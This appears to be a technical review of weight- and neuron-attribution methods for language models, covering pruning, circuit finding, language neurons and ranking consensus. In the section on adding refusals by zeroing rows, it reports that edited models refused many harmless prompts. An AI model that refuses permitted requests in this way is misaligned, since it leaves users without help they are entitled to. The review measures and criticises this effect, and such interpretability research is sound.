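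The researchers zeroed the weights with the most extreme scores in three language models, then tested the models on programming, mathematics and common sense. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tests. In one example, Qwen3-4B with 8,000 zeroed weights answered an arithmetic problem about a boy named Greg by repeating "Greg" over and over. When the researchers chose the same number of weights by magnitude alone or by gradient alone, the model solved the problem.

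Magnitude and gradient each miss many of these weights, but LRP and IG might not. In a ReLU network, the basic LRP score of a weight is the weight times its gradient. If LRP's target is the loss, ranking weights by the absolute value of their LRP scores would therefore give the same order as ranking them by the absolute value of weight times gradient. AttnLRP changes the gradient in some layers of a transformer, so it would need to be tested to see whether it still finds the same weights.

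The sign of the score turned out to be a poor guide. If a weight's score is positive, the gradient predicts that deleting the weight will raise the loss, and if it is negative, that deleting the weight will lower it. Datta and colleagues found that the models collapsed in both cases. A simple loss shows how this can happen:

ℓ(θ) = (θ − 0.9)²,  with θ = 1

Deleting the weight raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.81, although its gradient of 0.2 and score of −0.2 predict that the loss will fall by 0.2. The weight is slightly too large, so shrinking it a little would help, but setting it to zero goes far past the best value. IG along a path for this one weight would give the true change of 0.80. When pruning by a single gradient, it is therefore safer to rank weights by the absolute value of their scores than to assume that those with negative scores can be deleted.

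Most of the weights with extreme scores were in the last layers, but Datta and colleagues found higher average scores in early and middle layers. The audit also found that LRP and IG gave early and middle layers the highest average scores. These findings are consistent because a late layer can have mostly unimportant weights and a few that the model cannot do without.

### Protecting weights instead of deleting them

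People also use importance scores to decide which weights to protect during training. A language model that learns a second task often gets worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses LRP to find the weights that matter for earlier tasks and gives them smaller updates while the model learns a new one, letting less important weights change freely. The researchers report less forgetting than with other methods, both when they trained all the weights and when they used LoRA.

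Their version of LRP divides relevance differently from the one in the pruning studies. At each linear layer, half of the relevance stays with the weights and half goes through the inputs to earlier layers (biases keep their full share). In the two-neuron network from the LRP section, whose output is 5, the second-layer weights now score 1 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 3, and the first-layer weights score 1.5, −1, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of 6, −4, 1 and 2. Each layer's weights keep their order, but the first layer's scores shrink by a factor of four and the second layer's by a factor of two. In a deep network, this would lower the weights of early layers in a global ranking. It doesn't affect rankings within each weight matrix, which Liu and colleagues use when they compare tasks.

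That comparison motivated their method. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-3B to write summaries and another to complete code, and found little overlap between the most important weights for the two tasks. When they trained a single copy on summaries and then on code, the overlap was larger. They conclude that learning the second task probably changes weights that the first one needs.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The first case compares scores from two different models, while the second compares scores from a single model. Because each score includes the weight as a factor, two rankings from the same model will tend to agree more, regardless of what the model learned or in what order. A fairer comparison would score both tasks on the copy trained only on summaries, then score both again after that copy had also learned to complete code.

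The reported reduction in forgetting doesn't depend on this argument, but it is weaker evidence about individual weights than a deletion test. If LRP marks an unimportant weight as important, that weight learns more slowly and other weights can make up for it. So a method can protect a model well from forgetting even if its ranking of weights is too inaccurate for pruning.

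## Do the scores find the parameters behind a particular behaviour?

A row that a language model needs for ordinary text may not be specifically involved in choosing "are" over "is" or in refusing a request. To find the parts behind one behaviour, researchers score them on prompts that call for it, usually paired with prompts that differ only in the relevant detail. Most of these researchers rank activations rather than weights, but an activation is often the output of a neuron row, so the results are relevant to rows too.

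### Attribution patching and RelP

Attribution patching estimates the effects of activation patching for all parts together, by multiplying each activation's change by its gradient on the original prompt:

estimate(n) = average of [(n(patch) − n(original)) · ∂L/∂n]

L is again the quantity of interest. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with LRP's propagation coefficient ρ:

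RelP(n) = average of [(n(patch) − n(original)) · ρₙ]

Both need two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

A normalisation layer shows why the replacement helps. Suppose the layer divides the vector (n, 1) by its length, the target is the first coordinate of the result, and n is 3 on the original prompt. The gradient with respect to n is only 0.032, because raising n also raises the divisor. RelP treats the divisor as a constant, so its coefficient is 1/√10, or about 0.316.

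| Value patched in for n | True change in target | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.95 | −0.09 | −0.95 |
| −3 | −1.90 | −0.19 | −1.90 |
| 1 | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.63 |

RelP is exact in the first two rows. In the last row, it overestimates by more than attribution patching underestimates, so it isn't always more accurate.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, which end in phrases like "John gave a drink to". The table gives the Pearson correlation with the activation patching results, rounded to two decimals, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

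| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
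| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP is ahead in 23 of the 24 comparisons. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching scores only 0.006, while RelP scores a nearly perfect 0.956. The gap must come from the normalisation layers and the activation functions, because the two methods differ only there in that model. GPT-2 has no gated products, and the researchers used the basic rule for its linear layers and no special rule for attention.

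RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. With only one model of that size, we can't tell whether the cause is size or something particular to Qwen. Each score also sums over all the dimensions of a layer's output, so errors on single neurons can cancel. These correlations are therefore only indirect evidence about neuron rows.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

The indirect-object test had no IG in it. For that comparison, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues turned to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars". They scored single neurons and also the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features. They kept the parts that scored above a threshold, fixed all others at their average activation, and computed

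circuit faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(model) − L(nothing))

where L(nothing) is the value with every part at its average. If the margin between "have" and "has" is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged and 3 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.75.

RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those of IG with ten steps, and its neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful than IG's. RelP needs only one backward pass, while IG needs ten. Using features instead of neurons made a larger difference than the choice of method. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

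Arora and colleagues, who found that RelP beats IG on this task in Llama 3.1 8B, got almost full faithfulness from about 200 MLP neurons. Earlier work had scored the outputs of the down projection. They scored its inputs, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and they attribute part of the improvement to this change. In a Llama model, each of those inputs is the product of one gate row's output (after the nonlinear function) and one up row's output, so a behaviour that depends on a few hundred gate and up rows may be spread over far more down-projection rows. Their explanation for the smaller circuits is that the nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which favours putting meaningful quantities in single neurons during training. Nothing similar favours single coordinates of the residual stream.

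The figure of 200 is less impressive for anyone who wants to edit weights, for two reasons. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two units, whereas deleting a row of weights removes that neuron at every position. The sentences also all came from four templates.

### IG on connections

The main IG-based tool for finding circuits is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains, edge attribution patching scores the connections between parts instead of the parts. The score of the connection from u to v is the change in u's output between two prompts, times the gradient at v. EAP-IG averages that gradient over points on a path between the two prompts. In one version the path runs over the inputs, and in the other it runs over each layer's activations.

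The benchmark *MIB* tests such rankings. It keeps the top-scoring 0.1% of a model's connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, replaces the rest with values from another prompt, and takes the area under the curve of circuit faithfulness. A random ranking scores about 0.25. These are averages over its eleven combinations of model and task:

| Ranking | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single gradient, mean values as replacement | 0.47 |
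| Single gradient, values from a counterfactual prompt | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, path over activations | 1.30 |
| EAP-IG, path over inputs | 1.56 |

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives the same averages for the two IG versions. IG over the inputs beat the single gradient on all eleven combinations. But changing the replacement values raised the single gradient's average by 0.46, almost as much as IG then added. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, warns that the choice of replacement values can reverse the ranking of methods.

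A faithfulness score can exceed 1 because some parts of the model work against the behaviour. Suppose a margin is a − b, with a = 5 and b = 3. The model's margin is 2, but a circuit with only a has a margin of 5 and a faithfulness of 2.5. The benchmark can therefore give higher scores to circuits that leave out parts that shape the model's behaviour. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) criticise the score for this in *Matryoshka Attribution*. They also object that it measures area on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate it. Half the range lies between circuits with 50% and 100% of the connections, which is of little interest to someone who wants the top 1%.

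LRP variants have done well on the benchmark too. The paper on neuron circuits in Llama reports that RelP outperformed the other attribution methods on the model it tested. By September 2026, however, a different kind of method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), led the official leaderboard with a score of 5.6, ahead of the runner-up's 1.95. MAttr gives each part an adjustable score and learns the ranking by trial. At every training step it draws a random number k, keeps roughly the top k parts, blends the others towards their values from another prompt, and adjusts all the scores in the direction that best preserves the behaviour. In the researchers' own tests, it significantly outperformed every method they compared, including IG and AttnLRP.

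They also prove that a single step of this training gives, on average, a version of IG with the scores shifted to centre on zero. IG can therefore be seen as the first step of a longer search, before the method has learned anything about how the parts interact. Some of MAttr's lead probably comes from training on the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. This is not a problem if the logit difference is what one cares about, but the gap between 5.6 and 1.95 is a poor estimate of how much better MAttr's ranking would be for another purpose.

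### Adding refusals by zeroing rows

Circuit benchmarks check whether a model can still do something with only the chosen parts, whereas Eswar and colleagues tried to change what a model does. In the second half of their audit, they compared scores on harmful prompts with scores on matched benign prompts, zeroed the rows that stood out, and measured whether the model now refused harmful requests. They did this in four instruction-tuned models for five topics: hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. Each test used 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts not used in the scoring, and a separate classifier identified refusals.

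The unedited LLaMA-3.1-8B refused between 2.4% (legal) and 48.8% (hate) of the harmful prompts, depending on the category. After edits chosen by LRP, IG or a combination of the two, it refused 82% to 95% of the harmful prompts about hate and crime. The edited model refused at most 8% of the matched benign prompts, and its perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. Editing rows chosen by mean activation instead cut refusals on hate from 48.8% to 12.4%.

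Eswar and colleagues then compared the rows selected with LRP to layer-matched random rows. The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused, with the random control averaged over three draws.

| Topic | LRP's rows | Random rows in the same layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Crime | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Adult | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Medical | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
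| Legal | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

LRP does much better here than on general text, where its rows did no better than random rows in the same layers. The choice of rows clearly matters for refusal, but the differences between LRP and random rows overstate how much refusal the edit added. On hate, deleting random rows pushed refusals well below the unedited model's 0.49, so LRP's gain is about 0.33 over the unedited model, compared with 0.54 over random rows. Random deletion can also break a model so badly that it can't write a coherent refusal, which would explain the zeros for medical and legal prompts, where the edits removed the most rows. The control therefore can't show whether LRP selected rows connected with refusal or avoided rows the model needs to write at all.

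Each reported rate is also the best of 36 settings. Neighbouring settings were within about 0.1 to 0.2 of the best, a meaningful loss but far smaller than most of the differences in the table. Eswar and colleagues ran the layer-matched control only for LRP and only on this model, so IG's refusal edits have not been checked in the same way.

The edits were less selective than the 8% figure suggests. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, rose from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. The model had apparently learned to refuse prompts that only resembled the topic. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the hate and crime edits. The most damaging edits for medical and legal prompts reduced arithmetic accuracy to zero and raised perplexity to between 40 and 52. The model also refused harmful prompts from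 another set, SorryBench, at rates of 0.76 to 0.98 for hate and crime. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just producing the opening words that both the scoring and the classifier use, but it doesn't rule out that the model had become too ready to refuse.

On the two small LLaMA models, IG's edits produced more refusals than LRP's in nine of the ten combinations of model and topic. The exception was medical prompts in the 1B model, where LRP's edits produced more (0.59 against 0.52). On LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method did better in some of the ten cases. Eswar and colleagues relate this to layer depth. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP favours late layers for this task and IG favours early ones, and they suggest that the better method for a given model is the one that favours the layers where that model computes refusal. They formed this explanation after seeing the results, so testing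 it would require a prediction about a new model.

They also describe refusal as concentrated in the MLP, but the concentration is slight. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 77.6% of LRP's top rows belong to gate or up projections. Random selection would give 67%, because two thirds of all the rows they ranked belong to those projections.

### Different rows, similar effects

LRP and IG both produced refusals, but they chose mostly different rows. The Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was 3% to 6% for every model and topic, which means each method shared about 6% to 11% of its chosen rows with the other. Random selection would give a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5%, so the methods agree more than they would by chance, but the overlap is still small.

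Zeroing either set is therefore sufficient to add refusals, and neither set can be *the* location of refusal. A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model complies whenever

a + b + c + d > 3.5

and all four parts equal 1. Removing any one of them lowers the sum to 3 and makes the model refuse. One method may pick a and another b. Both have found a part that works, and neither has found anything special about its choice.

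Eswar and colleagues interpret their result this way and call the underlying structure redundant. They cite work that found several independent directions for refusal in the residual stream, but also papers that trace refusal to a single direction and, in one case, to a single MLP neuron. Low overlap doesn't settle the question, because it can also arise without redundancy. If a signal runs through an early row, then a middle one, then a late one, cutting it at any point has the same effect. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, IG selects early rows and LRP selects late ones, which fits a single pathway cut in two places about as well as it fits several separate mechanisms. Zeroing both sets together would help distinguish these explanations. If the contributions add up, as in the toy model, removing more of them should push the model further towards refusal. If the rows lie along one pathway, zeroing the second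 set should change very little.

If one method picks a gate row and the other picks the matching up row, the count of shared rows treats this as a disagreement, although the two edits are equivalent. Counting MLP neurons instead of rows would fix this, but it probably wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, because LRP's half rule gives both rows of a pair the same relevance, so LRP tends to select them together.

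### How consistent are circuits?

The same pattern appears in circuit research. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied EAP-IG and RelP to five models and six tasks, with 1,000 prompts per task. It defined a task's circuit as the parts that scored in the top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts.

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's parts that belong to the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
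| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Overlap between EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for one task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

For whole heads and MLP blocks, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.23 for EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits on the same task. The refusal experiment had a similar result on Qwen3-8B, where LRP's rows for hate and crime overlapped by 0.45, far more than LRP's and IG's rows did for either topic. In the circuit study, by contrast, single-neuron circuits for unrelated tasks hardly overlapped.

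The large overlap between tasks comes mostly from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing only the parts exclusive to one task's circuit usually hurt performance on other tasks as much as on that task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

Single neurons are more specific to a task, but few of them recur across prompts. On average, more than 95% of the neurons that score highly on one prompt are missing from the task's circuit. Averaging scores over a calibration set therefore identifies a small common core and omits most of what the model uses on a given prompt. Removing this core usually harms performance on the task, but on indirect-object prompts, removing the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged, even though RelP's scores for whole layers closely match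 activation patching on that task. In the one model where sparse autoencoder features were tested, they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

### Neurons for a language

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, use LRP to look for neurons that serve a particular language. They apply AttnLRP to the MLP neurons of LLaMA2-7B, on texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They don't rank neurons by average relevance, though. They compute the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance across texts in one language:

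kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where μ is the mean relevance and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme values. A neuron with relevance 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, and one with relevance 1 on half of the texts has a kurtosis of 1. Multiplying every relevance by ten changes nothing. The selection therefore depends on how unevenly a neuron's relevance is spread, and not on how large it is, which makes CRANE a rather indirect test of LRP's scores.

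Le and Li zeroed the neurons CRANE selected and compared the damage with that from zeroing neurons chosen by LAPE or at random. LAPE picks neurons by how often they fire in each language. The random neurons were equal in number to CRANE's and came from the same kinds of modules. Zeroing LAPE's neurons had almost no effect. The table gives accuracy on one test per language after zeroing CRANE's neurons and after zeroing random ones.

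| Neurons zeroed | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| CRANE's for English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| CRANE's for Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| CRANE's for Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, as many as for English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Random, as many as for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

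CRANE found neurons specific to Vietnamese but not to Chinese. Removing the neurons it selected for Vietnamese lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points, more than the score for either other language, while removing random neurons lowered it by 1.2. Removing the neurons it selected for Chinese lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, about half as much as removing random neurons did, and lowered the Vietnamese score by more. Le and Li write that CRANE beats both controls in every setting on their measure of selectivity, but their table lists 0.078 for CRANE on Chinese and 0.153 for random selection.

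The "English" neurons seem to be ones that the model relies on in all three languages. All three tests have four answer options, so guessing scores 25%. English lost about half of its accuracy above that level, Chinese over two thirds and Vietnamese three quarters. The raw drops of 11.0 points in English and 9.1 in Vietnamese make the neurons look mildly selective for English because the model's Vietnamese score was much closer to 25% to begin with.

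Le and Li also zeroed the same neurons in the chat version of the model without computing new scores. Vietnamese accuracy fell from 40.7% to 28.7%, so those neurons kept much of their role through further training. The effect for English and Chinese was weak.

### Locating a behaviour and editing it

A score that correctly locates a behaviour may not show where to edit the model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues questioned the link between the two in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which compared causal localisation with knowledge editing in language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites their work as evidence that causal localisation doesn't straightforwardly show how to edit a model, and offers its own finding as one reason: if many tasks share the same parts, an edit aimed at one task will affect the others.

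Editing a parameter can change an output that the parameter did not produce. Let F = a + b, with a = 4 and b = 0. All of the output comes from a, as any sensible attribution would show. Setting b to −4 brings F to zero, just as deleting a does, but it would be a mistake to conclude that b had been producing the output. It would also be a mistake to conclude from a refusal edit that the edited rows had been producing refusals. The unedited LLaMA-3.1-8B refused only 2.4% of the legal prompts, so it had very little refusal behaviour to locate. The edit shows only that the model refuses more often without certain rows.

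For practical purposes an edit may not need a correct account of the original mechanism. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, edit reasoning models so that irrelevant details in a mathematics problem mislead them less. Their method uses neither LRP nor IG. It compares activations on up to 20 problems with and without an irrelevant detail, and extracts directions in the residual stream that go with being misled. Each attention head or MLP neuron u then gets the score

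score(u) = d · c(u)

where c(u) is the vector that u adds to the residual stream and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. If c(u) is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the score is 3. The edit changes u's output weights so that it adds (0, 4) instead. This leaves most of what the unit does in place, whereas zeroing would remove all of it. The score takes no backward pass, and like mean activation it ignores what later layers do with the output. It differs from mean activation in having a target, the direction d.

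Averaged over five models and five sets of problems, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.5% on problems with irrelevant details and from 65.2% to 67.2% on the original problems. The best rival editing or steering method reached 60.1% on the problems with irrelevant details. These gains are good evidence that the directions matter, but weaker evidence about the choice of units, because the main comparisons are with other editing methods and not with the same edit applied to random neurons and heads. For attention heads, there was little selection to test, because SWEET edits every head with a positive score, regardless of rank.

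## Does averaging the two rankings reduce errors?

LRP and IG often misrank different rows. For instance, AttnLRP loses relevance at the softmax, while IG can miss a sharp change between two points on its path. If one method wrongly ranks a row last and the other ranks it sensibly, averaging the two ranks may prevent its deletion. Eswar and colleagues tested this with a selector they call Consensus-2. When they deleted 30% of the rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Consensus-2 gave a perplexity of 66, compared with 98 for IG and 830 for LRP. But when they deleted 10% of the rows of LLaMA-3.2-3B, it gave 257, compared with 34 for LRP and 26 for IG.

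### Averaging ranks instead of scores

LRP and IG scores have different scales, so averaging them can reproduce one method's ranking. Suppose LRP gives three rows scores of 600, 4 and 3, and IG gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The average scores are about 300, 2.2 and 1.6, which gives the same order as LRP alone. If we average the ranks instead, which are 1, 2 and 3 for LRP and 3, 1 and 2 for IG, we get 2, 1.5 and 2.5, so the second row comes first. Averaging ranks limits the damage from an exploding relevance score, because no row can rank higher than first.

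Averaging ranks in this way is the Borda method. For row i out of N rows, Consensus-2 computes

C(i) = ½ · [rank in LRP(i)/N + rank in IG(i)/N]

where rank 1 is the most important row. Least-relevant-first (LeRF) deletion therefore has to start with the largest values of C. (The paper's appendix says that it starts with the lowest, which under this numbering would delete the most important rows first. This is presumably a slip in the text.) Consensus-2 needs one backward pass for LRP and 16 for IG, so it costs hardly more than IG alone.

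Ranks discard the distances between scores, which matters most near the bottom of the list. Thousands of rows there may have almost the same score, so a tiny change in score can move a row by thousands of places. Near the top, a vital row and a moderately useful one may have nearly the same rank.

Giving the two rankings equal weight also doesn't guarantee them equal influence. In the attention layers of Qwen3-8B, the rows that Consensus-2 deletes at 30% overlap more with the rows LRP selects (a Jaccard overlap of 0.80) than with those IG selects (0.69). In the MLP layers, they overlap more with IG's rows (0.74, against 0.67 for LRP). Within any group of rows, the method that spreads its ranks more widely has more influence on the average.

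### When errors cancel

Treat each method's score as the true importance plus an error. If both errors have variance s² and their correlation is r, the variance of the averaged error is

(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2

If the two rankings' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging halves the error variance. At r = 0.5, three quarters of the variance remains, and at r = 1 averaging does not reduce it.

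The audit doesn't measure r. It reports a rank correlation between LRP and IG of 0.65 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.75 on Qwen3-8B, but some of that agreement could come from shared errors. The two methods must share some errors, because both give an inactive backup a score of zero. Both also scored the rows on the same 128 passages, so any gaps in that text affect both rankings.

Averaging is less useful when one method is much noisier than the other. If the errors are independent and have variances of 1 and 4, the average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. This is lower than the mean of the two variances, 2.5, but higher than the better method's variance of 1. With independent errors, an equal average beats the better method only if the other method's variance is less than three times as large.

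Unequal weights can do better. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is

0.8² · 1 + 0.2² · 4 = 0.8

which beats both methods. But choosing these weights requires knowing how noisy each method is and how their errors are related. If the errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the noisier method would be exactly zero, even though its scores contain real information.

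Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, give a guarantee that holds whatever the correlation. For two methods with errors a and b, it comes down to an identity:

(a² + b²)/2 = ((a + b)/2)² + ((a − b)/2)²

The mean squared error of the two methods equals the squared error of their average plus a term for how far they disagree. Since the disagreement term can't be negative, the average's squared error is never higher than the methods' mean squared error. If the methods' errors are 3 and −1, their mean squared error is 5 and the disagreement term is 4, so the average has a squared error of 1, the same as the better method. If the errors are 3 and 1, the mean squared error is still 5 but the disagreement term is 1, so the average has a squared error of 4, while the better method alone has 1.

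The theorem is less relevant to pruning than it seems. It assumes that each part has a true score, but the damage from deleting a row depends on which other rows are deleted with it. It also concerns squared error over all parts, while pruning depends only on which rows fall below the cutoff. A ranking can therefore have a lower average error and still place a vital row below the cutoff.

### Eight rows

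In a hypothetical example, eight rows are labeled A to H in their true order of importance. LRP ranks C last, IG ranks B last, and each keeps the other seven rows in the correct order.

| Row | LRP rank | IG rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| H | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Pruning two rows would remove C and H under LRP's ranking and B and H under IG's, so each ranking would lose one important row. The averaged ranking correctly removes G and H.

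Averaging has reduced the two errors but not eliminated them. If a third row has to be removed, B, C and F are tied at an average of 5, so the next row removed may well be an important one. If both methods had ranked C last, its average would be 8 and it would be removed first.

Averaging can also delete rows that neither method would have deleted. Suppose LRP ranks row X last and IG ranks row Y last, but each ranks the other's last row high, and both rank row Z second to last. If only one row is deleted, either method alone would keep Z, but the averaged ranking deletes it. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 9.6% of the rows that Consensus-2 deleted at a 10% rate were in neither LRP's nor IG's bottom 10%. At a 30% rate, the corresponding share was 1.3%.

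### Consensus-2 on five models

The table compares the perplexity of Consensus-2 with that of whichever single method did better on the same model at the same rate.

| Model | Better single method, 10% | Consensus-2, 10% | Better single method, 30% | Consensus-2, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 29.3 (LRP) | 31.7 | 288 (LRP) | 149 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 25.6 (IG) | 257 | 599 (LRP) | 120 |
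| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 18.3 (IG) | 16.2 | 98 (IG) | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0 (IG) | 28.8 | 229 (IG) | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.3 (LRP) | 46.1 | 135 (IG) | 141 |

At 30% pruning, Consensus-2 has the lowest perplexity of all seven selectors on four of the five models and comes close to IG on the fifth, Gemma. With Consensus-2, the user also doesn't need to know in advance whether LRP or IG suits a given model. At 10%, where the pruned models are still somewhat usable, it beats both single methods on only two of the five models.

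Consensus-2's lead at 30% probably doesn't depend on the particular calibration sample, at least on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the two models where Eswar and colleagues varied it. On both, Consensus-2 beat IG with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 passages. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, its perplexity was 79 with only 8 passages, lower than IG's with all 128. When the calibration passages came from web pages, its perplexity rose from 66 to 85, while IG's more than doubled. We would expect these results if each of the two averaged rankings contains some noise from the calibration text that the other does not.

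The accuracy tests are less favourable to Consensus-2. At 10%, the better single method was more accurate than Consensus-2 on every model, although by less than one percentage point on four of them. At 30%, Consensus-2 was ahead on three models. Its largest lead was on LLaMA-3.2-3B, where it averaged 34.1% against 28.6% for IG, but 34.1% is only about three points above guessing. On Gemma-3-12B, where its accuracy was highest, it averaged 50.3% against 46.2% for IG, but that lead comes entirely from LAMBADA, the last-word test, where it scored 44% and IG scored 10%. IG was very slightly ahead on the other seven tests taken together.

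### The failure on LLaMA-3.2-3B

With 5% of the rows deleted from LLaMA-3.2-3B, Consensus-2's perplexity was 16.0, lower than LRP's 18.2 and IG's 17.2. It then jumped to 257 at 10% and 323 at 15%, before falling to 240 at 20% and 75 at 25%. With 10% deleted, its accuracy was 32%, about the level of guessing, compared with 44% for LRP and 53% for IG.

Rieger and Hansen's theorem doesn't rule this out, since perplexity is not a squared error in the scores. One possible cause is that averaging moved a vital row into the bottom 10% after both methods had ranked it just outside theirs. The audit does not give the number of such rows in this model.

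The recovery at 25% needs a different explanation, because every row deleted at 20% is still missing at 25%. Deleting more rows must have undone some of the damage. Rows with opposing effects could produce this pattern. Suppose an activation is

y = 1 + a − b,  with a = b = 100

Deleting a changes y from 1 to −99, and deleting b as well brings it back to 1. If the averaged ranking puts a just below the 10% cutoff and b somewhat higher, the model breaks at 10% and recovers once b is deleted too. Each method alone might avoid the problem by ranking a and b close together. Nobody has checked whether this happened, but one could find out by restoring small groups of the deleted rows and seeing which group repairs the model.

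### Averaging with a shuffled ranking

Eswar and colleagues ran several controls on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to find out why Consensus-2 works. In one, they averaged LRP's ranks with randomly shuffled IG ranks, using five random seeds. If Consensus-2 works because of the information in IG's ranks, the shuffled version should do no better than LRP alone.

The shuffled average did much better than LRP alone. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity fell from 830 with LRP to 119 with the shuffled average and 66 with the real Consensus-2. On Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 724, 276 and 187. Measured in average loss, averaging with meaningless ranks produced about three quarters of Consensus-2's improvement over LRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and about 70% on Qwen3-8B. The researchers conclude that averaging two lists does not produce the advantage, but this is true only of the last step, from 119 to 66 on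 LLaMA-3.1-8B.

It is surprising that averaging in a random ranking helps, because deleting random rows is normally disastrous. If the shuffle covers the whole model, more than a third of the deleted rows come from outside LRP's bottom 30%. Redundancy may explain this. Suppose ten rows do the same job and any one of them is enough. Each gets a small share of the relevance, so all ten land at the bottom of LRP's ranking, and pruning by LRP alone deletes them all. With a random second ranking, even a row at the very bottom has about a 23% chance of surviving a 30% cut, so the chance that at least one of the ten survives is 92%.

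Another possible explanation is that the researchers shuffled IG's ranks only within each layer, so the shuffled list still contained information from IG about which layers matter. Their description doesn't mention this restriction, but it doesn't rule it out.

The audit doesn't include the more useful control, which would keep IG's ranks and shuffle LRP's. IG is the better method on both models, so this control would test whether LRP adds anything to it. If shuffled ranks improve IG as much as LRP's real ranks do, the drop from 98 to 66 is little evidence that LRP helps.

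### Rows on which the methods agree or disagree

Other controls chose which rows to delete by whether the two rankings agreed. The strict intersection deleted rows in the bottom 30% of both rankings, while Veto-LRP and Veto-IG each deleted rows in the bottom 30% of only one. All three gave lower perplexity than Consensus-2. The researchers infer that rows on which LRP and IG disagree carry "stronger causal signal than the agreed set", and suggest basing future selectors on disagreement.

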